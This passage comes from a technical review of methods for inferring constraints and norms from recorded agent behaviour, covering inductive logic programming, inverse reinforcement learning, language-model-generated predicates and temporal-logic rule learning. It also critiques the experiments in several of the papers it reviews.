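Popper needed a new search as well as a new score. When a rule forbids a recorded run, the original Popper discards every hypothesis that contains it, which would rule out the ban on red after one crossing. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, developed a version called MaxSynth that discards a hypothesis only when it can't have the best score. It keeps imperfect rules that cover at least one example and then searches for the best combination of them. The score follows the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest description of the rules and their exceptions together:

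`cost(H) = length of H + number of examples that H gets wrong`

With these equal weights, MaxSynth would learn no rule in the room, because having no rule costs 2, one for each missed negative, while a ban on red costs 3. Hocquette and colleagues note that users can weight the three parts of the cost differently, as in the ILASP example. In their experiments, MaxSynth handled up to about 30 per cent noise. Many older ILP systems could also handle noisy data, by learning rules that fit only some of the examples, so Hocquette and colleagues reject the common criticism that ILP can't. Newer systems that guarantee the shortest program, however, usually required a perfect fit. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) describes a related method that reportedly outperforms minimum description length and can learn from positive examples alone.

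### Exceptions, weights and degrees of certainty

Rules can also treat a violation as an exception. If the robot crossed b because its battery was low, and the background knowledge records this, the following rule explains all ten runs:

`:- at(T), red(T), not low_battery.`

This rule has a length of 3 and gets no examples wrong, so it scores 3, which is better than the 4 for a plain ban on red. A single penalty for red could not express this explanation. But any other fact that was true only of that run would work just as well. If the robot crossed b on the only Tuesday in the recordings, ILASP could learn that red tiles are forbidden except on Tuesdays.

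A weak constraint gives a rule a weight. When several weak constraints have the same priority, the solver adds up their weights, so a rule can set a price in steps:

`:~ at(T), red(T). [5@1, T]`

`:~ steps(N). [N@1]`

The 5 is the weight and the 1 after the @ sign is the priority. These lines mean that avoiding a red tile is worth five extra steps. They are as easy to read as a ban, and the weight is close to the penalty of 4.5. They still rank R3 first every time, so they don't predict how often the robot will cross red. With many weights at the same priority, a reader would have to add them up for each route to find out what the robot will do.

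The best evidence that ILASP can learn such preferences from inconsistent people is a survey in which 60 people compared ten cars in pairs. Some contradicted themselves, for example by preferring one car to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. ILASP correctly predicted 88 per cent of the comparisons that Law and colleagues held back, and 86 per cent in a harder test on cars it had not seen. The rules it learned for one person were still easy to read: choose a hybrid, then an automatic sedan, then a smaller engine, then any sedan. However, the survey recorded stated preferences and didn't test whether people keep to a rule.

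Each *possibilistic* rule has a degree of certainty instead of a penalty. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows these degrees to be numbers or words, such as "slightly", "highly" and "absolutely". A conclusion is as certain as the least certain step in the argument for it. If several arguments support the conclusion, it takes the certainty of the strongest one. For example, if red tiles are "highly" certain to be forbidden and tile b is "absolutely" certain to be red, then b is "highly" certain to be forbidden.

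The words are easy to read, but a reader can't tell from "highly" whether the robot will cross red once in ten runs or once in a thousand. The examples must also come with degrees of certainty, which recordings of behaviour don't include. The rules have no variables, so the observer would need a separate rule for each red tile and would lose much of the brevity that made rules attractive. Hu and colleagues tested their program only on ordinary rules without degrees, so the possibilistic version has no experimental evidence yet.

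### Several demonstrators with different preferences

When demonstrators have different preferences, a single model of them all can misclassify those differences as constraint violations. Traffic recordings, for example, include both hurried and cautious drivers. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, assumes that the demonstrators want different things but obey the same hard constraints. Its method, MOCI, repeatedly estimates how likely each type of demonstrator is to have produced each run, fits a reward to each type, and adds the shared constraint that most improves the likelihood of all the runs, choosing only from states that nobody visited.

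In the main test, one simulated agent liked grass and another liked rocks, and neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled runs, MOCI recovered both preferences and the ban on water, but it also inferred bans on some harmless tiles that neither agent had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

Separating the demonstrators doesn't seem to account for most of this advantage. In a further test with 50 random datasets, MOCI had an error of 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two, and both standard deviations were above 0.03. The user also has to specify the number of types in advance, and MOCI doesn't handle soft constraints. A run that enters a forbidden state has zero probability for every type, so one careless demonstrator can still eliminate a true constraint.

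The shared constraint is itself an assumption. Suppose the ten runs in the room came from a group of robots, with about 11 per cent of the runs made by robots with no ban on red and the rest by robots that never cross it. This group would take R1, R2 and R3 exactly as often as a single robot with a penalty of 4.5 steps. We could not distinguish the two explanations from any number of unlabelled runs in this room, but we could with a record of which robot made each run, or with a longer detour. If R3 grew to six steps, the single robot would cross red on about 45 per cent of its runs, while the group would still do so on about 11 per cent.

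## Who supplies the vocabulary, and whether what is learned transfers

Somebody had to record which tiles were red before any program could learn a ban on red tiles. Defenders of inductive logic programming (ILP) consider such background knowledge a strength because it lets a program generalise from a few examples. Critics answer that whoever wrote the predicate `red` did much of the learning. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) gives an example from protein research, where an ILP system can find rules about binding sites only after specialists have defined predicates for properties such as the distances between atoms.

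A grid of 81 tiles has 2^81 possible sets of forbidden tiles, but the four properties red, grey, wet and dry gave Popper only 55 short hypotheses to search. Labelling one tile as allowed or forbidden can at best halve the remaining candidates, so identifying one set of tiles takes 81 labels, while identifying one of the 55 hypotheses might take as few as six. Choosing those four properties can therefore save up to 75 labels, provided that the true rule is among the 55.

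The saving comes from the short list of candidates rather than from logic. Scobee and Sastry's statistical method would save as much if the observer gave it the same 55 hypotheses.

### What people write by hand

For an ILP system, people write the predicates, the translation from raw states into facts, and the language bias. *ALBI* (2026) explains that in Popper the bias also specifies which arguments are inputs and which are outputs, and limits the number of variables, literals and rules.

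A neural learner doesn't need predicates, but people still make similar choices for it. The learned cost function in Baert's thesis is a weighted sum of features:

`c(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a)`

Here φ turns a state and an action into a list of features, and λ holds a weight for each feature. Training adjusts the weights much as MESC-IRL adjusts its penalties. In the simplest version, a person writes the features by hand, but for larger environments Baert replaces them with a neural network.

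| What people supply | ILASP in the combined method | Baert's learned cost function |
|---|---|---|
| Description of states | Predicates and a translation from raw states | The numbers that the network receives |
| Limits on the answer | A language bias | The size and form of the network |
| Prediction of unconstrained behaviour | Transition probabilities and, optionally, a reward (Baert's substitute needs only the recordings) | A reward and a simulator |
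| Settings | The number of rounds | The number of rounds, a weight on randomness and learning rates |

A badly chosen setting can do as much damage as a missing predicate. In Baert's method, the observer sets the weight on the learner's bonus for random behaviour. With a weight of 0.0001, a simulated swimming robot broke the true constraint on 0.2 per cent of its steps. That figure rose to 33 per cent with a weight ten times smaller, and to 12 per cent with one ten times larger. Baert recommends tuning the weight for each environment, but an observer who doesn't know the constraint can't measure these violations to guide the tuning.

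Writing a predicate such as `carOnTheRight` requires an understanding of traffic, while finding a good weight requires an understanding of the algorithm and the resources for many training runs.

### Thresholds on raw measurements

An observer can avoid writing a predicate such as "too close" by letting a program find the threshold. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, do this without any negative examples. They describe each recorded state-action pair by a list of measurements, such as speed and distance to the edge of the road. A *one-class decision tree* starts with a box that contains all the recorded values, then divides it:

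1. For each measurement, estimate how densely the recorded values lie along its range.
2. Split the range into intervals around the peaks.
3. Keep the measurement whose intervals divide the data most cleanly.
4. Repeat inside each interval, down to a chosen depth.

The tree's final boxes together cover the recorded behaviour, and the extracted formula forbids everything outside them. In a small example, an agent crosses a square from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding a block in the upper left. The tree finds two boxes that form an L, which gives six prohibitions. One of them describes the block:

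`x > 0.1 and x < 0.7 and y > 0.3`

The other five only exclude the margins of the square, where the agent had no reason to go. The tree treats areas the agent didn't visit as forbidden, which is a numerical form of the closed-world assumption.

To remove excess prohibitions, Baert and colleagues train a new agent with the formula as its cost function and count how often it breaks each one. They delete those it almost never breaks, reasoning that a ban on something unrewarding is probably not a real constraint. In the example, only the prohibition above remains. Unlike building the tree, pruning it requires a reward and a simulator.

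The paper wrongly claims that a union of boxes is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. In the L, the midpoint between the allowed points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) lies in the forbidden block. This error undermines the argument that a policy is safe if its average measurements fall within the boxes. The practical method still works because it checks each state-action pair separately.

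Baert and colleagues tested the trees on two simulated robots, a simple "point" and a two-wheeled "car", which had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The learned formulas led to nearly the same rewards and costs as the true constraints, while Baert's neural cost function failed to produce a satisfactory policy. But 16 of the tree's 20 measurements came from sensors that measure how close the robot is to a hazard in each direction. The designers had already specified what counts as a hazard, so the program only had to learn how close was too close.

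The highway test used recordings of real drivers on German motorways, with ten measurements covering speed, gaps to other cars and distance to the road's edges. The tree's limits included a forward speed between about 74 and 171 km/h and a minimum gap of 18.83 metres to the cars ahead and behind. Agents trained with the formula left the road and hit other cars less often than both agents with no constraints and agents with penalties that engineers had designed for those two failures. Nobody knows the drivers' true constraints, so collisions and departures from the road are only indirect measures of whether the formula is right.

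One of the learned prohibitions looks wrong. It forbids driving in the right-hand lane when the road is nearly empty, although German drivers are supposed to keep right. Baert and colleagues call the prohibition debatable. Pruning would not reliably remove it, because a reward-seeking agent would often drive in that lane and so break the prohibition often enough for it to be kept.

The rule-learning network in the 2023 workshop paper also finds its own thresholds. Baert and colleagues tested what happens when some of the recorded agents ignore the constraint:

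| Runs that ignore the constraint | Learned rule | Overlap with the true region |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

The paper concludes that the method copes with up to 20 per cent of the recordings being bad, but at that level the lower edge of the region has moved by more than three units. If a person had defined the region in advance, bad recordings might have led the program to reject the rule, but they could not have moved the region's edge. The method is intended for states with many variables. Each comparison in the network can combine all of them in a weighted sum, so a single condition for the simulated ant could involve 113 numbers.

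### Predicates that a program invents

Thresholds work for quantities that somebody already measures. *Predicate invention* goes further, by having an ILP system define concepts that are missing from its background knowledge. At Baert's junction with traffic lights, a system could define one predicate to cover all four red-light rules, beginning with the western approach:

`inv_1 :- beforeJunction(west), go(east), tls1.`

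Three similar definitions and the ban `:- inv_1.` would complete the constraint. By ILASP's count, this takes 17 literals, compared with 12 for the original four rules, so a learner that prefers short hypotheses would not invent the predicate. The new predicate shortens the program only if other rules use it too.

Current systems also need help from people to invent useful predicates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADVENT* that the ILP system Metagol builds new predicates from handwritten templates, and that Popper needs declarations of the form a predicate may take. Without such guidance, there are too many possible definitions to search. The invented predicates are also hard to read, because names like `inv_1` don't describe what they mean. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using language models to name them, partly to make debugging easier.

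### Predicates from language models

Yang and colleagues have language models write the whole language bias. One model reads sample descriptions and proposes predicates, types and limits on the rules. A second checks the proposal for gaps and duplicates, and the two revise it for up to five rounds. A third model translates every description into facts, and MaxSynth, the noise-tolerant version of Popper, then searches for the rules.

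They tested this on two invented tasks with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong. Depending on the language model, accuracy was about 88 per cent at judging whether shoes suit a business occasion, and 77 to 81 per cent at classifying arrangements of coloured pieces. A method in which language models wrote the rules themselves did better on the shoes, with 95 to 98 per cent, but managed only 47 to 60 per cent on the pieces, where the rules involve relations between objects. (It failed completely with a fourth model.)

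The vocabulary was fairly easy to find in these tests because Yang and colleagues had generated the descriptions from logical facts. A sentence about a black leather shoe, for example, already contained the words "black" and "leather". Yu and colleagues object that predicates obtained this way cover only what the text states explicitly.

Their own system, ADVENT, looks for concepts that the data don't name. The task is to learn nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the language model won't recognise the game. The model sees five positive and two negative examples and proposes a predicate. Prolog then runs the predicate on further examples and returns the results, and the model can revise its proposal, for up to three rounds in all. Finally, an older ILP system called Aleph searches for a rule. For a hand with one pair, ADVENT produced this predicate:

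`has_duplicate_rank(Hand) :- exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2), C1 \= C2, rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R).`

The condition `C1 \= C2` requires two different cards. Aleph couldn't add this condition by itself, and it learned none of the nine types without a language model when the cards had no fixed order. With unchecked predicates from a language model, Aleph found the correct rule in 58 per cent of trials, averaged over seven models. The rate was 73 per cent when the models criticised their own predicates and 80 per cent when Prolog tested the predicates.

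ADVENT also keeps its predicates for later tasks. Without this store, the success rate fell from 80 to 67 per cent. The store helped most with hands that combine earlier concepts, such as the straight flush, where success rose from 63 to 94 per cent. It slightly lowered success on the plain flush, which needs only one concept.

The comparison with Aleph alone overstates the benefit of using language models, because a person could have removed the obstacle to learning pairs by adding one predicate for "different cards". Yu and colleagues didn't compare the invented predicates with a vocabulary written by an expert.

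In *ALBI*, people still supply the list of allowed predicates, but the language model proposes the rules, and limits on their size are no longer necessary. The system loses Popper's guarantee of finding a solution if one exists, because the model doesn't check every hypothesis.

The experiments by Yang and Yu used labelled positive and negative examples. Recordings of good behaviour don't provide the negatives, so an observer of an agent would need to get them another way, perhaps from Baert's likelihood step. A language model would then probably suggest "facing a red light" for a junction without help, because people write about traffic in those terms. It would have less to draw on if the agent's designers had built in a rule that nobody had written down.

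### A rule learner that needs no retraining

In *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, Phua (2026) tries to make a learner independent of any particular vocabulary. The Neural Rule Inducer (NRI) describes each property by 18 statistics instead of its name. These include how often the property is true among positive examples and among negative ones, and how strongly it goes together with other properties. Phua trained the network on random logical formulas with 6 to 12 variables. Given a new table of examples, the network returns a rule without further training.

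On simulated formulas with 12 variables, NRI recovered 99.5 per cent of rules with a single condition and 81.7 per cent of those with three conditions joined by "and". When the true formula had four alternatives with three conditions each, it recovered only 24 per cent. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, NRI's accuracy was 87.4 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for two conventional rule learners, although both did better than NRI on clean data.

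Phua also tested NRI on 14 public datasets, using about a fifth of each to find the rule. NRI's average accuracy was 69.7 per cent, while the best of the methods trained separately on each dataset averaged 82.7 per cent. NRI did better than all of these methods on diabetes data, with a rule that combines high glucose and greater age. But on at least four datasets it did worse than a program that always guesses the more common answer. On the hepatitis data, NRI scored 55.9 per cent, while that program would score 79.4 per cent.

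NRI doesn't need training for each new task, but someone still has to choose the properties. Phua converted the numerical columns into true-or-false ones by splitting them at the median. The current version has no relations between objects, so it can't represent "next to an occupied tile" unless somebody adds that as a column. It also wouldn't settle the tie between "red" and "wet" in the room with three routes, because the two properties have identical statistics when only tiles a and c have labels.

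### Carrying a constraint to another robot or task

The claim that rules transfer better than learned costs is hard to judge, because researchers have tested the two in different ways. Baert learned a neural cost function from the simulated ant, then used it to train an ant with two disabled legs and a point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. On both, the cost function did slightly better than Malik's method and much better than the two other methods compared, with higher rewards and fewer violations.

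Each robot needed its own reward and a new round of training, but nobody had to rewrite the constraint, because it concerned the robot's position. A network that relied on the angles of the ant's joints would lack its inputs on a robot without legs, so somebody again has to choose the vocabulary, restricting the inputs to quantities that both robots share.

Baert's test of the traffic rules used a new map but the same kind of car, so the rules stayed the same but the predicates had to be redefined. The test of the ant's cost function instead changed the body and kept the place the same. A cost function that had learned "left of this line" would be useless on a new map unless the line was in the same position.

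The one-class trees provide a test of readable formulas across both robots and tasks. No one had to redefine anything, because all the robots reported the same 20 measurements. The table gives the average reward, with the true safety cost in brackets:

| Formula learned from | Point, goal | Car, goal | Point, push | Car, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 13.9 (27.9) | 4.9 (35.1) | 0.6 (54.5) | 0.7 (47.4) |
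| Car, goal | 12.2 (41.0) | 15.1 (33.7) | 0.9 (50.3) | 0.7 (48.7) |
| Point, push | 0.5 (4.5) | 0.1 (6.5) | 0.6 (26.2) | 0.4 (18.7) |
| Car, push | 0.1 (13.9) | 0.3 (14.4) | 0.5 (25.7) | 0.5 (24.6) |

Baert and colleagues report that transfer worked best between robots doing the same task, but even there the results are mixed. With the car's formula for reaching a goal, the point robot kept most of its reward, but its cost rose by almost half. The car lost two-thirds of its reward when it used the point robot's formula.

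Formulas learned on one task worked badly on another. Robots using the box-pushing rules to reach a goal stayed fairly safe but hardly ever got there. When robots pushed a box using the goal-reaching rules, the safety cost roughly doubled. The thresholds reflected the speeds and distances normal in the original task, along with whatever they captured about hazards. A formula that described only the hazards should have worked for both tasks, since the robots had to avoid them in each.

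## Constraints on the order of events, and direct tests of rules against rewards

An observer can check a ban on red tiles one step at a time, but some rules depend on what has already happened. *ILCL* gives the example of a mobile robot that must wait until a traffic signal turns green. If the light stays green while the robot crosses, this is still a rule about single states, like the red-light rules that Baert's method learned. But suppose the light is dark except for a green flash lasting one step, and the robot may cross at any time after the flash. When the robot is at the junction and the light is dark, an observer has to know whether the flash has already happened to tell whether crossing is legal, because the robot's position and the colour of the light are the same either way.

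No list of forbidden state-action pairs can express this rule. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would discard the pair "at the junction, light dark, cross" as a candidate constraint because it appears in the recordings, and Baert's combined method would make it a positive example. Both would therefore allow the robot to cross without waiting. A reward on single states and actions can't express the rule either. It can favour waiting in the dark, favour crossing, or make the two equally good, but it can't favour waiting before the flash and crossing after it.

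### Operators for time

*Temporal logic* can express such rules. The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), comes from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `X p` | p holds at the next step |
| `G p` | p holds now and at every later step |
| `F p` | p holds now or at some later step |
| `p U q` | q holds eventually, and p holds until then |
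| `p R q` | q holds up to and including the step where p first holds, or forever if p never does |

The rule for the flashing light is `(not cross) U green`. A ban on red tiles is `G not red`, and any list of forbidden pairs can be written in this form.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, constructed a minimal case with three states, equivalent to a hall between two rooms. The rule is that the agent must always go on to the room it didn't just leave, but the state "in the hall" does not record where it came from. An agent that always turns left keeps coming back from the left-hand room, so it breaks the rule on every visit to the hall except perhaps the first. Arnold and colleagues mistakenly calculate that any fixed choice breaks the rule half the time. That is the rate for tossing a fair coin, which is the best an agent can do without memory.

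The problem extends beyond contrived rules. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for each of three ways of defining a task, some tasks have no suitable reward on single steps. It also provides algorithms that find such a reward when one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which such a reward exists for three further classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the agent should avoid risk.

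### Adding memory to the state

Statistical methods can handle this by adding the missing history to the state. For the flashing light, one extra bit is enough, set to 0 before the flash and 1 afterwards. The rule then becomes an ordinary forbidden pair, "bit 0, cross", which the greedy algorithm could find.

A more complicated rule needs a *finite automaton*, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states when certain events occur. Pairing every state of the environment with every state of the automaton gives a larger decision process, the *product*, in which the current state again contains all the relevant information. A *reward machine* is an automaton that also outputs rewards, which can depend on its internal state. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) shows that a program can learn one from experience, and *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement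 Learning* (2022) uses reward machines to infer rewards.

It is hard to know which past events to remember. If 20 events might matter, recording whether each has happened multiplies the number of states by about a million. Some methods avoid the problem by assumption. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), for example, considers only constraints that do not change over time.

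### Norms against rewards in 2018

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compared reward inference with *norm inference*, which searches for a temporal formula that explains the behaviour. They considered demonstrators that follow a norm and demonstrators that maximise a reward, but ran only two of the four combinations:

| Method | Demonstrator follows a norm | Demonstrator maximises a reward |
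|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Wrong on 30 to 70% of steps | Not run, assumed to work |
| Norm inference | Not run on the same task | Often close to the demonstrator's reward |

In the task with a norm, a robot looks after a patient and must give care exactly when the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step, the patient has a 10 per cent chance of giving consent and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing it. The state contains the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step. In each of 500 trials, a planner given the norm produced 30 runs of 30 steps, and a standard reward-inference program learned from them. In every trial, the resulting robot gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care on 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

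The state contains more history than Kasenberg and colleagues recognise when they attribute the failure to missing history. A robot that has obeyed so far can infer the patient's wishes from its last action, which the state records, so it only has to follow each new signal and otherwise repeat that action. This policy needs no further memory, and a reward for each correct state-action pair would produce it.

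The program, however, learned one reward value for each of the six states, regardless of the action. The robot's action doesn't affect the next signal, and the current state doesn't affect what the action leads to, so under such a reward the same action is best in every state. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half the time, which fits the result. The experiment is therefore evidence against rewards that depend only on the state, but not against every reward without memory. The intended argument would work if the state left out the robot's last action. There would then be no signal on 80 per cent of steps, and a robot without memory would be wrong on about half of those.

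To score a candidate norm φ, Kasenberg and colleagues compare the observed agent with one that moves at random:

`score(φ) = Viol(φ, observed agent) − Viol(φ, random agent)`

Viol is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a run for the rest to satisfy φ, with later steps counting for less. A genetic algorithm searches for short formulas with low scores. As with Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, a good rule is one that the observed agent keeps and another agent would break. But here the other agent acts at random and has no goal, so the score can't distinguish obeying a rule from pursuing a goal.

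The second experiment tested what happens when there is no norm to find. In each of 50 trials, the demonstrator moved around a 4-by-4 grid with a random reward in every cell, and its actions failed 20 per cent of the time. Norm inference produced one or more formulas, and a new agent followed each of them. In many cases the new agent collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator, but the results are shown only in a scatter plot, with no average. Such a grid favours the method, because the best plan is often to reach a rewarding area and stay there, which a formula such as `F G corner` describes well.

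### The intentional stance as a wager

Kasenberg and colleagues explain this result with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what an object will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the last the *intentional stance* and notes that it can be useful even if the object has no beliefs or desires. Similarly, an observer can predict an agent well by attributing a norm to it, even if the agent only maximises reward.

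They present the choice between assuming a reward and assuming a norm as a wager. An observer who assumes a reward may be unable to express what a norm-following agent is doing. An observer who assumes a norm can still describe much of what a reward-seeking agent does, so wrongly assuming a norm is the less serious mistake. This argument is reasonable if the observer wants to predict behaviour in the same environment. It is weaker if the observer wants to know what an agent will refuse to do, because a description of goal-seeking can look like a rule. For example, the rule "stay in the corner" would stop being accurate if somebody moved the reward, and the experiment did not test that.

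They also answer the objection that the designer could add the missing history to the state. Knowing in advance which history matters is almost the same as knowing the norm. If the state records the whole history, the agent never returns to the same state, so it can't generalise. The remaining option is to learn the memory and the reward together. They argue that norm inference already does something equivalent, since a program can turn any LTL formula into an automaton that remembers just enough to check it. They accept that other mechanisms, such as neural networks with an internal memory, might also work.

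Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward machines directly from expert behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, prove that an observer who knows the optimal policy for long enough histories can recover the true reward machine, except for differences that the policy can't reveal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) uses labelled runs to train a neural network that summarises a run's history in a hidden vector. A policy without access to this vector could not fully comply with the constraint.

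The 2018 argument therefore still applies to rewards and costs without memory, but not to statistical inference in general. The 2018 experiments can't show whether logical or statistical methods need fewer recordings to find the right memory, because Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task. They expected the search for such a complex norm to take a long time.

### Learning an order from detours

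A rule about order is easiest to infer when following it makes the agent less efficient. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must collect a mug, then visit a coffee machine, then go to a goal. If the machine is on the way to the goal, the robot would visit it first anyway, so its path is no evidence of a rule. If the robot passes close to the goal, continues to the machine and comes back, its path is evidence of a rule, because going to the goal before the machine would have been shorter.

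Their method turns this into a search for a formula:

1. Find a formula of the smallest possible size that every demonstration satisfies and every known violation breaks.
2. Look for a cheaper run that also satisfies the formula.
3. If there is one, the formula permits too much. Add the cheaper run to the violations and return to step 1.
4. If no formula of the current size fits, allow a larger one.

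As in the room with three routes, the method has to allow for an imperfect demonstrator, so a cheaper run counts as a violation only if:

`cost(run) < cost(demonstration) / (1 + δ)`

Here δ is the largest fraction by which the demonstrator's cost is thought to exceed the lowest possible cost. If δ is 0.7, a run counts only if it costs less than about 59 per cent of what the demonstration does. Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns the shortest consistent formula if its language can express the true one, the planner in step 2 never misses a lower-cost run, and the demonstrations have no small local inefficiencies.

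From one demonstration of the coffee task, the method learned that the robot must visit the mug before the machine, but not that it must visit the machine before the goal, because following the second rule took no extra effort. After a second demonstration on a different floor plan, where the robot had to double back, the method recovered the full formula.

The method also worked on a simulated robot arm with seven joints, using two demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. The arm had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping its hand within certain angles after grasping the cup. The first candidate formula allowed the button and the cup in either order and restricted the angle only once the arm reached the customer. More efficient runs ruled out this candidate and then a second, and the third was correct. Each round took 30 minutes. The formula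 left out an irrelevant region that both demonstrations had passed through, because visiting it had not made the runs less efficient.

In a third test, a drone had to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. Chou and colleagues did not tell the program which shapes were the regions and which was the building, and gave it only a range for the weights on distance and smooth flight in the drone's reward. From one demonstration, the program wrongly identified one of the regions as the obstacle. With two, it found the right formula, and with all four it also recovered the weights. So the method can work without full knowledge of the reward, at least when the reward's form is known.

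### A search over formulas against a policy learner

Planning a cheaper run requires a model of how the robot moves. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park replace the planner with reinforcement learning. Their method is a game between two programs, one that proposes constraints and one that looks for profitable behaviour within them:

1. Start with a population of short temporal formulas. Each compares one or two measurements with thresholds, as in "the distance to blue is above θ until the distance to green is below θ′".
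2. Fit the thresholds and score every formula by the share of the learner's earlier runs that it rejects. A formula that rejects any demonstration scores zero, and larger formulas lose points.
3. Keep the best formulas and vary them by exchanging parts, replacing or deleting parts, and inserting operators. Score the new formulas and repeat.
4. Train a new policy to earn as much reward as possible under the best formula, and add its legal runs to the collection.
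5. Return to step 1 with the larger collection. After a set number of rounds, choose the formula whose policy is closest to the expert's actions.

The score in step 2 has the same purpose as Φ in the greedy algorithm, and a single violation in the demonstrations again eliminates the true constraint.

Step 4 needs two additions. The first is an automaton built from the formula, which gives the policy its memory. The second is feedback before the end of a run, because the program can't determine whether the run satisfied the formula until then. Cho and colleagues provide this feedback by measuring how badly each run violates the formula and dividing that amount evenly among its steps.

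They tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table shows results for one example formula per task, with reward measured relative to the expert's:

| Task | True constraint | Demonstrations | Runs with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
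| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and not elsewhere | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg insertion | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper while inserting it | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

These figures come from runs that fully obeyed the learned formula, so they measure the formula rather than the policy learner. The formula learned for the second navigation task has a gap. It has the form `(F blue U green) U red`, so a robot that starts at a red region satisfies it immediately, without visiting green or blue.

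The results are worse when the policy learner's own mistakes count. In the training environments, the highest violation rate was 32.5 per cent, on the first navigation task. In new environments, the rate for peg insertion was 63.3 per cent, though most of the peg violations were slight. Cho and colleagues point out that a whole run counts as a violation if one step is bad, and that their learner treats the formula as a penalty, so it sometimes breaks the formula for a higher reward.

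The five baselines did much worse. Three, including Malik's method, were neural methods that learn constraints on single states and actions. The other two were forms of reward inference that divide a task into stages. In new environments, the baselines broke the true constraint on more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except for Hier-AIRL, a staged method, on the wiping task. Its violation rate there was modest, but it often got stuck at the starting point. On the wiping and peg tasks, Malik's method and one other neural method earned high rewards in training, but mostly by ignoring the constraint.

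All the methods received the measurements that the true constraints used, so missing measurements do not explain why the baselines failed. But the three neural constraint learners could not represent an order of events, however much data they received. The comparison is strong evidence that these tasks require memory. A comparison that included a neural constraint learner with memory, or a method that infers reward machines, would better show whether logic itself helps.

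Cho and colleagues then used the learned peg constraint on a real robot arm. The simulated demonstrations had holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, while the real holes were tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The arm inserted the peg in all three cases and kept it in stable contact with the hole. Only the constraint transferred directly, and each new hole still required four hours of further training on the real arm. Success with three holes doesn't establish a success rate.

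### What these systems show about ILP

Chou and colleagues find formulas with a numerical optimisation solver, and Cho and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, so neither system uses inductive logic programming (ILP). The formulas combine named regions or threshold comparisons, and contain no variables for objects and no relations defined in background knowledge. The systems' success supports the claim that a short logical formula is a good way to represent a constraint, but not that an ILP system is the best way to find one. Chou's method does support the division of labour in Baert's combined position, since it gets violations from lower-cost runs and searches for a short formula that generalises from them.

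Cho and colleagues criticise earlier rule learners, including ILP methods, for often producing only constraints that apply at every step or at particular times. That limit comes from the vocabulary rather than from ILP itself. Suppose the background knowledge numbers the time steps and contains this definition, where S and T are times:

`green_by(T) :- green(S), time(T), S <= T.`

ILASP could then express the rule for the flashing light in one line:

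`:- cross(T), not green_by(T).`

The predicate `green_by` serves the same purpose as the extra bit in the statistical version, and a person has to think of each one.

ILP systems can also learn some of the memory themselves. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* uses ILASP to learn automata that track which subgoals an agent has reached. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) applies ILASP to recorded runs to learn rules for actions that continue over several steps. Cho and colleagues did not test an ILP system as a baseline, so their results don't show whether one could have learned the same four constraints.

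## Whether readable rules let people check an agent

Researchers often prefer logical rules because people can read them, but checking an agent also involves predicting its behaviour from the rules and spotting rules that are wrong. For example, Baert's method learned the rule `:- go(west).` from traffic at a junction. The rule means that the car may never drive west. A reader still has to work out its consequences, such as that the car will never reach a destination to the west, and notice that traffic law contains no such ban. Experiments suggest that people can often apply a correct rule but are much worse at spotting a faulty one.

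### Applying a correct rule

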